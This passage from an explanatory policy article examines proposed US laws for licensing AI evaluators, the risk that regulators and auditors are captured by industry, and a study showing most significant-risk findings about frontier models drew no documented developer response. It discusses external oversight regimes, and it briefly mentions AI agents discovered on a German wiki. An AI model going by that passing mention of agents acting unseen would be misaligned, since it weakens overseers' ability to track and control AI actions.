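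Other states have done less. Virginia's law, which Fathom (2026) announced in April, only orders a study. Fathom, which sponsored the Californian bill and has promoted the idea elsewhere, also reports that Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot. In Minnesota, a licensing bill was in committee in April (FastDemocracy, *HF 4544*, 2026). Illinois does require audits under SB 315, which Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed as enacted by August. The auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for AI.

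The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would have a federal official license and oversee private verifiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the July version as waiting in House committees. By December there was a revised version and a rival bill, the MONITOR Act, which also relies on private verifiers. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge a third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, to be the strongest. It would put government evaluators inside the companies, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

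The six companies in the White House accord have until January 31 to set minimum standards for their internal controls, according to Stan. The auditors who are supposed to check those standards are due by December 31, so they may be in place a month before the standards are.

### Capture and the closed shop

SB 813 lets a verifier take market-rate fees from the company it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The Institute for Law and AI objects that developers would still be choosing their own auditors, and would prefer to make developers buy liability insurance. The threat of losing its licence gives a verifier some reason not to be lenient, but Ross Anderson thought the same threat too weak to discipline security laboratories. It would be weaker still if only two or three organisations could do the work. The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the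 Enron scandal reduced the five giant audit firms to four, and losing another would be very disruptive.

The regulator could also come to serve the industry. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, partly because it keeps out competitors. California's agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Sceptics who worry about industry capture distrust the engineers, and those who worry about ideology distrust the safety experts. The law allows the agency to add well-known critics but doesn't require it to.

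Existing evaluators might benefit if only licence holders could do the work, because they have the experience to write the criteria and then meet them. Newcomers would also struggle with the costs. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI* cites the roughly $400,000 of free model use that OpenAI gave METR for the Hugging Face investigation. Part of the remedy is to limit licensing to audits required by law and leave everyone free to test models and publish what they find. The Nightingale Collective, for example, did not need a licence to discover OpenAI's agents on a German wiki.

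Industry groups also objected to the bill. *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier version, quotes the California Chamber of Commerce's complaint that seven commissioners could not know enough about every use of AI. The final law dropped the commission. TechNet, a trade association, warned that states would create conflicting standards. Conflicting standards would be a real problem, but the same analysis shows that industry groups opposed an earlier auditing bill partly because AI auditors had no common standards.

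These objections don't justify leaving evaluators unchecked, but they do affect what a licence should depend on. Under SB 813, applicants submit their qualifications and methods but don't have to show how often they are right. The agency still has a year to add a proficiency test or a trial with planted flaws. Without one of these, a licence would mainly show that an evaluator had submitted a good application.

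### Does anybody act on the findings?

An accurate evaluator may still achieve little if developers ignore it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on November 18, 2026, looked for public evidence of what happened after outside evaluations. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

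| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Those that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with no specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86%) |

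Only 25 of the 179 findings led to a documented response that met the study's standard, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% may include findings that companies acted on, because the study counted a response only if the company documented it publicly and explicitly credited the finding. Developers often have reasons to fix a problem quietly, including embarrassment and the risk of alerting attackers. If they had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings with no counted response, they would have acted on 57% of the significant findings. The researchers also had to judge whether a response was proportionate, and other people might judge differently. A documented fix also might not work.

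The study supports the narrower conclusion that outsiders usually cannot tell whether an evaluation changed anything. This also makes it harder to judge the evaluators. If a developer says nothing, it may have ignored a serious warning, or its engineers may have tried to reproduce the problem and found nothing.

Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and conclude that formal procedures for response and follow-up could help. Under a simple procedure in American transport, the Secretary of Transportation must reply within 90 days to each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board and say whether the department will adopt it in full, in part or not at all, with reasons for any refusal.

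AI developers could accept the same duty, with a shorter deadline for urgent flaws. A developer that disputed a finding would have to say what it had tried, and a second laboratory could retest a random sample of the disputed cases. Over a few years, the replies and retests would show which developers fix problems and which evaluators' findings usually hold up.
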